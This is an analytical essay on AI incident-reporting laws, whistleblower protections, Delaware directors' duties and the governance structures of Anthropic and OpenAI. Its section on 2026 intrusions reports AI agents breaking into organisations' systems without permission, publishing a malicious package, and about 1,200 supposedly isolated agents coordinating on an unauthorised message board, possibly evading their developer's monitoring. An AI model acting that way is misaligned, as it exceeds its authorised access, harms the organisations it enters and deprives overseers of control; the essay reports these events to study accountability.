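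Suppose a model acting on its own wipes the billing records of 40 hospitals, causing $900 million of damage but injuring nobody and deceiving nobody at the developer. The developer would not have to report the incident in any of the three states. If the loss of control also injured one patient, the developer would have to report it, even though the financial damage would be the same.

The EU's definition covers much smaller events. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code gives signatories two days to report such a disruption and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days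 to report a death and fifteen to report the remaining harms.

The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, so it may take much longer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what signatories must report, including the chain of events, the root cause and the affected parties. So a developer may have to identify its victims to the AI Office without contacting any of them.

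### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that take a series of actions on a computer by themselves) entered the systems of several organisations without permission.

| Organisation entered | Intrusion | Developer knew | Victim told | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Already knew by 16 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Not established | 10 September | Not established |
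| Three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure | During tests going back to April | By 30 July | Not established | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Companies entered by Google's Gemini | May | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A duty to notify therefore could not have alerted Hugging Face any sooner. But Hugging Face could have learned from a notice who the attacker was, and from OpenAI's logs where the agents had been.

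The Australian government learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal, part of the national health insurance system, 84 days after it happened. If the developer knew within a week, it kept quiet for eleven weeks; if it found out only on 9 September, it acted quickly but its monitoring had failed. A notification deadline would fix only the first problem, so a developer also needs to keep and check records of what its agents do.

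Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one model published a malicious software package during the Anthropic break-ins, and that the package ran on 15 systems. If the first break-in happened in April, at least 91 days passed before the public announcement. For the Gemini intrusions, the month alone is not enough to calculate the delay. A public announcement like Anthropic's helps a victim only if it names the victim or the developer contacts the victim directly.

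Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. It required a developer to report an intrusion only if the intrusion injured somebody, did more than $1 billion of damage, or involved the model deceiving its developer in the way described above. The Hugging Face case comes closest to meeting the deception condition. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. A regulator could argue that the agents were evading OpenAI's monitoring, and that the test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents disobeyed it by using the board but did not deceive it.

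If the incident did qualify, and each reporting period began when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, reports would have been due by 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California, although it is less clear how far the EU duty covers unreleased models in tests. None of these reports would have gone to Hugging Face.

### How the news reaches a victim

A state agency that receives a report can pass it on but does not have to. California's officials may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but not to a foreign health ministry, which is not on the list. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's government, but not a private hospital.

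The public cannot obtain the reports through a public-records request in any of the three states. They will get a yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The details in each summary will be anonymised, so a victim who reads it may not recognise her own case.

Data-protection laws fill part of the gap. In the EU and every American state, an organisation that loses personal data must often notify the people affected. But a hospital cannot warn its patients about a break-in it has not noticed. If the developer knows about the break-in and stays silent, both the hospital and its patients learn of it later.

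An invented example shows how the delay raises the risk of harm. Suppose an agent leaves a stolen password where others can find it, and each day there is a 1% chance that a criminal uses it. The chance of misuse is about 3% if the victim changes the password after three days, and about 57% if the victim changes it after 84 days.

California's lawmakers kept reports secret because they found that publishing them "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Criminals could certainly exploit a published weakness that nobody has repaired. That is a good argument against telling everyone, but it hardly applies to the owner of the system, who has to repair it.

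### Whistleblowers as a second channel

An employee may know about an intrusion the company has decided not to report. California protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

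An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way anyway. This burden on the company matters because an employer can nearly always find some other complaint about a person it wants to dismiss.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Directors who receive these reports will find it harder to claim later that they did not know of the problems.

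Similar rules apply in Illinois from 1 January 2027, and employees there can also report to the state's emergency agency. New York's negotiators removed the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Workers there must rely on the state's general labour law.

The California and Illinois AI rules may not protect an engineer who learns that her company's agent has copied a clinic's records, because one clinic's losses are far below the $1 billion threshold. General whistleblower laws may still protect her if she reports a suspected crime to the authorities. Nothing in the new AI rules protects her if she calls the clinic, although that would be the fastest way to limit the damage.

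The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further, covering contractors and even shareholders as well as employees, and protecting people who go public if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* still thought the protections had gaps and asked for a dedicated whistleblowing channel at the AI Office. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

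### Does publication change what companies do?

The best argument for these laws is that they make a developer's voluntary safety promises binding once it publishes them in a framework. Once Illinois's framework rules begin in 2028, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined in all three states. If it materially weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Customers can then ask for better terms or buy elsewhere. Someone who is later injured can use the published risk assessments in court as evidence of what the company knew.

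There is some evidence from other industries. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied a rule that made larger water suppliers in Massachusetts mail customers yearly reports on water quality. They estimate that the rule cut violations of drinking-water standards by 30% to 44%, even though households could hardly switch supplier. But water suppliers are easier to hold to account than AI developers, because they answer to local officials and test for a fixed list of contaminants, and no equivalent list exists for frontier models.

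The penalties may also encourage companies to make vague promises. Promising to halt training at a specific threshold carries more legal risk than promising to "consider appropriate safeguards", because a breach is easier to prove. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" discourages this vagueness, as do Illinois's independent audits, but a company may pass an audit of whether it followed its framework even if the framework is weak.

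Critics of disclosure can point out that most outsiders cannot act on the information. A retired teacher who reads that a new model has passed a danger threshold has no shares in the developer to sell, and avoiding the model does not stop it from attacking her bank. She can report an incident to the state agency, but its officials are required to review developers' reports but not hers. Publication protects her from a $10 trillion loss only if it prompts someone with the power to stop the model to act in time.

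This objection is much weaker for a notice about a particular intrusion. If a clinic learns which account an agent used, which records it opened and what software it left behind, the clinic can lock the account, remove the software and warn its patients. The notice takes the developer little extra work, since the developer needs the same facts for its own investigation. A useful rule would cover every unauthorised entry, whatever the damage, and require notice within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that its model was responsible.

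New York's regulator could do part of this without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. Covering smaller intrusions would probably require new legislation. A developer could act before either happens by writing the 72-hour promise into its published framework. Breaking the promise might then expose the company to a penalty, although it could argue that a small intrusion falls outside a framework meant for catastrophic risks.

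## Whose interests directors must serve

A board of directors can stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company has heard of it, so it matters whose losses the directors have to consider. Delaware law governs this for Anthropic and OpenAI, which, like most large American companies, are incorporated there. Judges of Delaware's Court of Chancery rule on directors' conduct without a jury, and appeals go to the state's Supreme Court.

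### Care, loyalty and the benefit of the doubt

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting without a proper valuation. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company ahead of their own interests and to act in good faith. Directors breach this duty if they steer a contract to their own firm or knowingly neglect their job.

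Courts are more lenient with directors than these duties suggest. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted honestly and believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut the presumption loses, even if the decision turned out badly. If the directors stood to gain personally, the judge may instead apply the "entire fairness" test, which requires them to prove that both the negotiation and the price were fair.

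One argument for this leniency is that shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so large gains in some make up for ruin in others. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, quotes a federal judge who wrote in 1982 that punishing boards for risky choices might therefore hurt shareholders in general. This argument holds for a failed product but not for a disaster that pulls down the whole market, because the shareholders' other investments fall too.

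A year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that excuses directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Nearly every large company now has one. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law, and a judge can still order a careless board to stop a transaction. But if a board carelessly approves a model that wipes out $500 billion of the company's value, the shareholders recover nothing from the directors unless they can prove something worse than gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness.

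### Must directors watch for catastrophes?

Directors must at least try to find out about serious dangers. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it bribed doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to the board. He called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026). The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his rule in 2006. Directors are liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. Both count as bad faith, so the charter clause does not protect them.

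For years shareholders almost never won such cases. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries spread listeria, and three people died. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and alarming test results never reached the directors. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers often briefed the board on operations. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead anyway. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* explains that because food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it.

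The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (2021), after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports, and the shareholders alleged that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. The court called the dead and their families the "primary victims", then turned to Boeing and its shareholders, the only victims the suit could compensate.

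The parties settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing. Directors' insurance paid all of it (The D&O Diary, *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million*, 2021), so the directors paid nothing themselves. The crashes had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion (Montgomery, *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal*, 2022), so the company recovered roughly 1% of its loss. The bereaved families had to rely on other claims. The board reforms were probably the more useful part of the settlement. Boeing created an independent safety committee, promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

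These reforms later protected the directors. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts, and shareholders sued again. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board had discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders used 95 pages of their complaint to describe reports the board had received, and argued that nearly every update on manufacturing risks was a warning. But according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a warning counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors, points clearly to lawbreaking or serious damage to the company, and relates closely to the harm that follows, and the directors consciously ignore it.

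A board can receive a lot of bad news without meeting that test. According to the opinion published by the Delaware Courts, Boeing's directors read in 2023 that efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying steps as complete had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Managers were still working on the problem, so the judge saw no bad faith. This is sensible, because managers would soon stop writing frank reports if every one became evidence against the directors. But it also means the law rewards a board for listening, whether or not its response works.

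KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Shareholders would therefore struggle to argue that the board has no oversight system. They would need to show that the directors ignored a specific warning, and the 2026 break-ins might count as one. If the directors did nothing about the break-ins and a later model shut down a hospital network by the same method, the connection would be close, but it would probably be too weak if the model instead helped someone make a pathogen.

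The danger must also involve more than business risk, because Delaware judges almost never hold directors liable for misjudging business risks. Zurn quotes a line from an earlier case, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white". Until recently, most catastrophic AI risks counted as business risks because they involved no breach of law. California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois have begun to change this, because a large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own published safety framework.

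In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose mine had exploded and killed 29 people, the Court of Chancery held that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it break the law for profit. This rule may matter more than the small fines. A developer might be willing to pay a $1 million fine to release a model a month early. Directors who knowingly approved breaking the law for that purpose would be disloyal, and the charter clause would not protect them from damages.

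### May directors put outsiders first?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may help outsiders if shareholders can expect to benefit too. A board can pay for months of extra safety tests, for example, on the grounds that a disaster would drive away customers. The benefit can be vague and distant, and judges seldom question it. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), however, the Court of Chancery cancelled a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site craigslist because the directors had adopted it to protect the site's public-spirited culture rather than to benefit shareholders.

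The rule is strictest when a company is for sale. In 1985, Revlon's directors favoured one bidder partly because he promised to support the price of notes the company had issued. The Supreme Court ruled that they had breached their duty of loyalty, since by then their job was to get shareholders the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have had to sell even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

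Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which section 362 of the Delaware General Corporation Law defines as for-profit companies that also aim to produce a public benefit. Section 365 requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

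Section 365 makes the balancing requirement easy to satisfy. A decision meets it if the directors are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, and if it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a personal interest. Failing this test is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, so the usual clause can still excuse them from damages.

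Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to a person simply because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Humanity is the named beneficiary of Anthropic's purpose, but no member of the public can sue the board for neglecting that purpose. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can enforce the balancing duty.

Under section 366, the company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must set out the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of the company's success. A board could choose to count the researchers who use the company's model and leave out dangerous incidents. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company does not have to publish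 the report or have an outsider check it.

The status still lets directors say openly that they gave up profit to protect the public, which they could not freely do in an ordinary company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that investors may pay less for the shares as a result.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

Someone who saves through an index fund may lose more from a disaster through her other investments than she gains from the developer that caused it. According to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), James McRitchie, a campaigner for shareholders' rights, sued Meta's directors to try to establish a legal duty to consider such losses, with support from the non-profit The Shareholder Commons.

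He argued that directors owe duties to shareholders, that sensible shareholders diversify, and that a diversified investor's returns follow the whole economy. He concluded that directors should not raise one company's profits by damaging its shareholders' other investments. The argument suited Meta well, because institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of its publicly traded shares. Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company with 13.6% of the equity and had tens of billions of dollars in its stock, so he gained when Meta did well even if other companies suffered.

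Laster dismissed the suit. Delaware's Supreme Court had always spoken of duties to a corporation and "its" shareholders, which he read to mean people in their role as investors in that one company. He cited *Revlon*, in which the company had recently issued notes in exchange for some of its shares. Many noteholders were therefore probably still shareholders, but the Supreme Court considered only their interests as shareholders. Laster also observed that McRitchie had rediscovered the problem of externalities, or costs that a business imposes on others, which governments can address through regulation and taxes.

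McRitchie's rule would also be difficult to apply in practice. Directors with large holdings in their own company would have a conflict of interest whenever its gains might harm the wider economy. They would then have to prove in court that their decisions had not harmed the economy as a whole, and few judges would want to calculate such effects. Laster did leave companies free to write a duty to diversified investors into their charters.

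McRitchie's argument is more convincing for catastrophes than for most of the harms he listed. Diversified investors can reasonably disagree about whether a social network costs the economy more than it contributes, but hardly any would gain from a collapse of the banking system. Still, a duty to these investors would cover only listed companies' losses. If people and businesses outside the stock market bore half the losses from a $3 trillion disaster, the duty would not cover that $1.5 trillion.

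### When creditors count

When a company is close to failure, its shareholders can gain from a gamble at the expense of its creditors. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of assets and $150 billion of debts, and can take a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $80 billion. Without the bet, shareholders receive nothing and creditors receive $100 billion. With the bet, shareholders have a 50% chance of receiving $30 billion, while creditors receive either $150 billion or $20 billion, an average of $85 billion. The bet moves an expected $15 billion from creditors to shareholders.

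Delaware law gives creditors little protection against this. In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the state's Supreme Court ruled that directors of a struggling but solvent company still serve the company and its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can sue the directors, but only on the company's behalf. The Court of Chancery added in 2015 that directors of an insolvent company may still take risks if they honestly think doing so will raise the company's value.

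The British rule applies earlier. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once they know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or nearly so, or that insolvency proceedings are probable. They must give those interests more weight as the company's outlook worsens. The case concerned a paper company called AWA, which paid its parent a €135 million dividend in 2009 although it might still have owed a large sum for cleaning up a polluted river in Wisconsin. AWA could pay its debts at the time and entered insolvency proceedings nearly ten years later. The court found that AWA's directors had not breached this duty, because a real but small risk of insolvency is not enough to trigger it. The creditor won on a separate ground.

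AWA's position resembles that of a developer facing large injury claims. Someone a model has already harmed is a kind of creditor, and the British rule could stop directors from paying out the company's cash while her case is pending. The rule would rarely stop a dangerous release, because future victims are not creditors before the disaster, and a developer that takes a 1% risk of ruin is usually solvent until then.

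### What a controller owes small shareholders

Controlling shareholders can take money from other shareholders by making the company deal with them on terms that are bad for the company. Suppose founders control a developer but own only a tenth of its shares, and they sell it their chip start-up, worth $3 billion, for $5 billion. The developer overpays by $2 billion. The founders bear $200 million of that as shareholders, and the other shareholders lose the remaining $1.8 billion.

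In a 2024 case about Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that controllers had to prove such a deal was fair unless both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes had approved it. Delaware relaxed this rule in March 2025 by enacting SB 21, amid fears that companies would move to other states, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for Delaware. One of the two approvals is now enough for most deals, if whoever gives it is informed and has no personal interest. A controller who wants to buy out all the other shareholders still needs both approvals or must prove that the price is fair.

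Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law after the company agreed to buy $117 million of assets from its controller. He argued that the law took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional powers and wiped out shareholders' existing claims, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. A deal with the required approval is now safe from court orders as well as damages, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

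The founders' 50.1% of the general votes probably makes them controllers of Anthropic under SB 21, and the trust may be a controller too because it has the power to elect most directors. Small shareholders would then depend heavily on the independence of the directors who review a deal. KSL reports that one founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that nominates directors.

Controllers have lighter duties when they only vote. Laster notes that they must not harm the company or its other shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence, and SB 21 has since removed damages for gross negligence. This leaves them room to be cautious. In a 2024 case, Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, had removed two directors to stop a liquidation. The judge upheld the removal because Lampert honestly and reasonably believed the plan would destroy value.

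### One delay under each rule

Consider again the developer worth $1 trillion whose new model has a 99% chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 1% chance of doing $3 trillion of harm. Suppose the board could instead spend six months fixing a flaw. Rivals would win some customers, which would cut the gain to $5 billion, and the chance of disaster would fall to 0.1%.

| Whose expected result | Release now | Delay |
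|---|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders | +$9.8 billion | +$4.0 billion |
| Investors who own the whole market | −$0.2 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| Everyone together | −$10.2 billion | +$2.0 billion |

The delay costs the developer's shareholders an expected $5.8 billion but makes everyone together $12.2 billion better off. A court would probably treat the two choices as follows.

| Rule | Release now | Delay |
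|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | Stands if the directors studied the risk and knew of no breach of law | Stands if they can link it to the company's long-term value |
| Public benefit corporation | Stands on the same conditions | Stands even if they say they did it for the public |
| Duty to diversified investors, which Delaware rejected | Directors with large holdings would have to prove it harmless | Would be much easier to defend |
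| Creditors in Delaware | Stands, because the company is solvent | Stands |
| Creditors in Britain | Stands, because a 1% chance of insolvency is not "probable" | Stands |
| Controller after SB 21 | Stands unless he gains a special benefit and the deal is neither approved nor fair | Stands if he honestly believes it protects the company |

Directors would be easier to challenge if the facts were different. If no director had ever asked about dangerous flaws, shareholders could bring a *Caremark* claim after a disaster. If the company had promised in its safety framework to withhold any model with this flaw, directors who knew of the promise and released the model anyway would be knowingly breaking the law. In an ordinary company, the delay would be open to challenge if the minutes recorded that shareholders would never benefit and that the board was acting purely for humanity. A well-advised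 board would reduce that risk by also recording that the delay protects the company's reputation.

The size of the risk matters only when it is extreme. With a 20% chance of disaster, even the shareholders would expect to lose $184 billion, and a judge might well conclude that no sensible person would approve the release. At 1%, directors of a public benefit corporation could argue that waiting would only let a more reckless rival go first. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A Delaware court would almost certainly accept either that policy or the opposite one, so the choice depends mostly on who can appoint and remove the directors.

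## Special shares and trusts that limit the controllers

In most companies, whoever holds the most votes appoints the directors, and so indirectly decides how much danger the company accepts. A special share carries votes, vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to its economic value, so it can change who makes that decision. Founders use special shares to stay in charge after selling most of the company. A company can also give one to a guardian body (a trust or foundation that is supposed to protect a mission). Anthropic has used special shares for both purposes. At OpenAI, a charitable foundation appoints the whole board.

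### Why one share can be so powerful

A Delaware company's charter can divide its stock into classes with different rights. After the board proposes a charter amendment, a majority of the votes can usually pass it, but a class votes separately on any amendment that would worsen its rights. If a class consists of one share, the owner of that share can veto such an amendment, even if someone else buys all the other shares.

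A merger can sometimes get around a veto over charter amendments, because it may replace the charter. In a 1989 dispute between Warner Communications and its shareholder Chris-Craft, the Court of Chancery held that a class with a vote on harmful amendments had no vote on a merger that had the same effect. Careful drafters therefore extend the veto to mergers explicitly. Bankruptcy is harder to guard against, since a court can approve a plan that cancels all the old shares and gives new ones to creditors. A guardian body could then lose its power just after a disaster, when the company is short of money and has the most reason to gamble.

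### The five classes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and employees | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
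| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single share keeps 50.1% of that vote even if Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares. Class N shares generally turn into Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The company's Public Benefit Fund owns roughly a twentieth of Anthropic, but all of its nearly 847 million shares are Class N, so the fund has no votes.

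The founders have more than 50.1% of the vote because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 1.6% of the total vote for each of them through these shares, which brings the seven to about 61% with the Class F share. Each founder can vote their personal shares freely. They decide together how to use the Class F share, normally by majority with one vote each, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk dominates.

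If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 in favor, and the proposal passes. Public shareholders would then decide the outcome, but such deadlocks should be rare because seven people voting yes or no cannot tie unless someone abstains or is absent.

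Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The founders now own about a tenth of the company, so after these gifts they would own about 2% and still control the general vote. In the earlier example of a release with a 3% chance of disaster, their share of the expected loss would fall from about $1.1 billion to about $0.2 billion. But they would also keep only 2% of the profits from a reckless release. The pledge therefore weakens the founders' financial motives both to take risks and to avoid them, and leaves more to their judgment and ambition.

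### What the trust can do

The trust has five seats and four trustees, according to Lichtenberg. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four made a career in AI safety, though they may be better than a specialist at judging whether a chief executive is being frank with them.

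*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose may have one. For example, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings holds a small number of shares through stock units, and a charitable fund he set up considered buying up to $300 million more in the offering.

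The trust elects four of the seven directors but cannot tell them what to do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the directors owe their duties to Anthropic and that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who would vote differently. That could work in a dispute that lasts for months, but it would be far too slow if managers planned to release a model within days.

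The trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. Loops reports that in early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three trust directors, two founders and one director elected by investors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote, so the trust's directors could lose every contested vote even though the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board.

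It is also unclear how much the trustees would know about a dangerous model. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in 2023 that the company had to notify it of actions that could significantly alter the business. A new model with a serious flaw might not count, in which case the trustees would depend on what directors and managers chose to tell them.

### How the trust can be overridden

The same lawyers explained that most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, plus that of the board or the shareholders. But they also included a fail-safe that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers over the trustees' objections. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

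According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let Anthropic convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any fail-safe for overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The listing seems to have changed who can dissolve the trust. Doing so now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which may be the same procedure. Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters, and employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If the future of the trust is one of those matters,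 employees would have votes on it in addition to those from their Class A shares.

How well this protects the trust depends on which votes count towards the majority.

- If the Class F share counts, the founders' 61% is enough, and the shareholder vote is a formality once all seven agree.
- If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 22% of the votes and need roughly 28% more from other holders.
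- If Class E shares count too, employees could have a larger say than their Class A holdings suggest.

Even the second version might not be hard to satisfy. NPR puts the employees' combined equity at $232 billion. At the first day's closing price, that is about 2.4 billion shares, or nearly a third of Class A. Employees and founders, who hold 22%, would then have a majority of roughly 55%. But the estimate may already include the founders' shares, and some of it is probably options, which carry no votes until employees exercise them. In that case the two groups would need help from other investors.

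Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust over a safety decision, such as whether to delay a model by two months for extra tests. Both groups have a lot of money at stake. If $232 billion were split evenly among 5,300 employees, each would have $44 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them $4.4 million. Tallarita also expects investors to pressure the company if safety decisions hurt the share price.

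The best remaining protection is that the founders must agree unanimously to dissolve the trust, so any one of them can block it. If each founder independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all seven would agree only about 21% of the time. But these seven left OpenAI together and have worked closely for years, so they are unlikely to decide independently. The protection would also weaken if some founders later left and the rule required only the remaining ones to agree. With three remaining, the same calculation gives a 51% chance of unanimous agreement.

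Somebody could also take away the trust's share while leaving the trust in place. Anthropic has planned for the Class T share ending up with an owner who is not bound by the mission. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But Delaware law makes those provisions easy to satisfy, so an owner who appointed willing directors could probably steer the company towards profit without breaking them.

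### When the founders' control ends

The founders' control has no fixed end date. The process of ending it starts once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. According to Libnanews, Anthropic takes back the Class F share 450 days later, without paying for it. The founders' control could therefore last about a year and a half after the fifth founder leaves.

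Five founders may not leave for decades. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. A deadline like that would be more useful to small shareholders than waiting for founders to leave, since they could plan around it. Thezvi expects the founders' control to last well past the time when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If so, the founders would still be in control for all the most important decisions.

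Afterwards, Class A holders would decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but the trust would still choose most of the board. The Standard reports that the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of their directors each year. Small shareholders would therefore gain votes but hardly any power over the board as a whole. Outsiders might still be safer then than they are now, because the trustees would no longer face a united group of founders.

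### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint and remove directors. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those have no votes. The Foundation also received a stake of about 26% in OpenAI Group, worth around $130 billion at the time. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

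The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the restructuring in court. They supervise charities on the public's behalf, since a charity has no shareholders to watch over its managers. Both agreed not to object in return for promises about how OpenAI would run itself.

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
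- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
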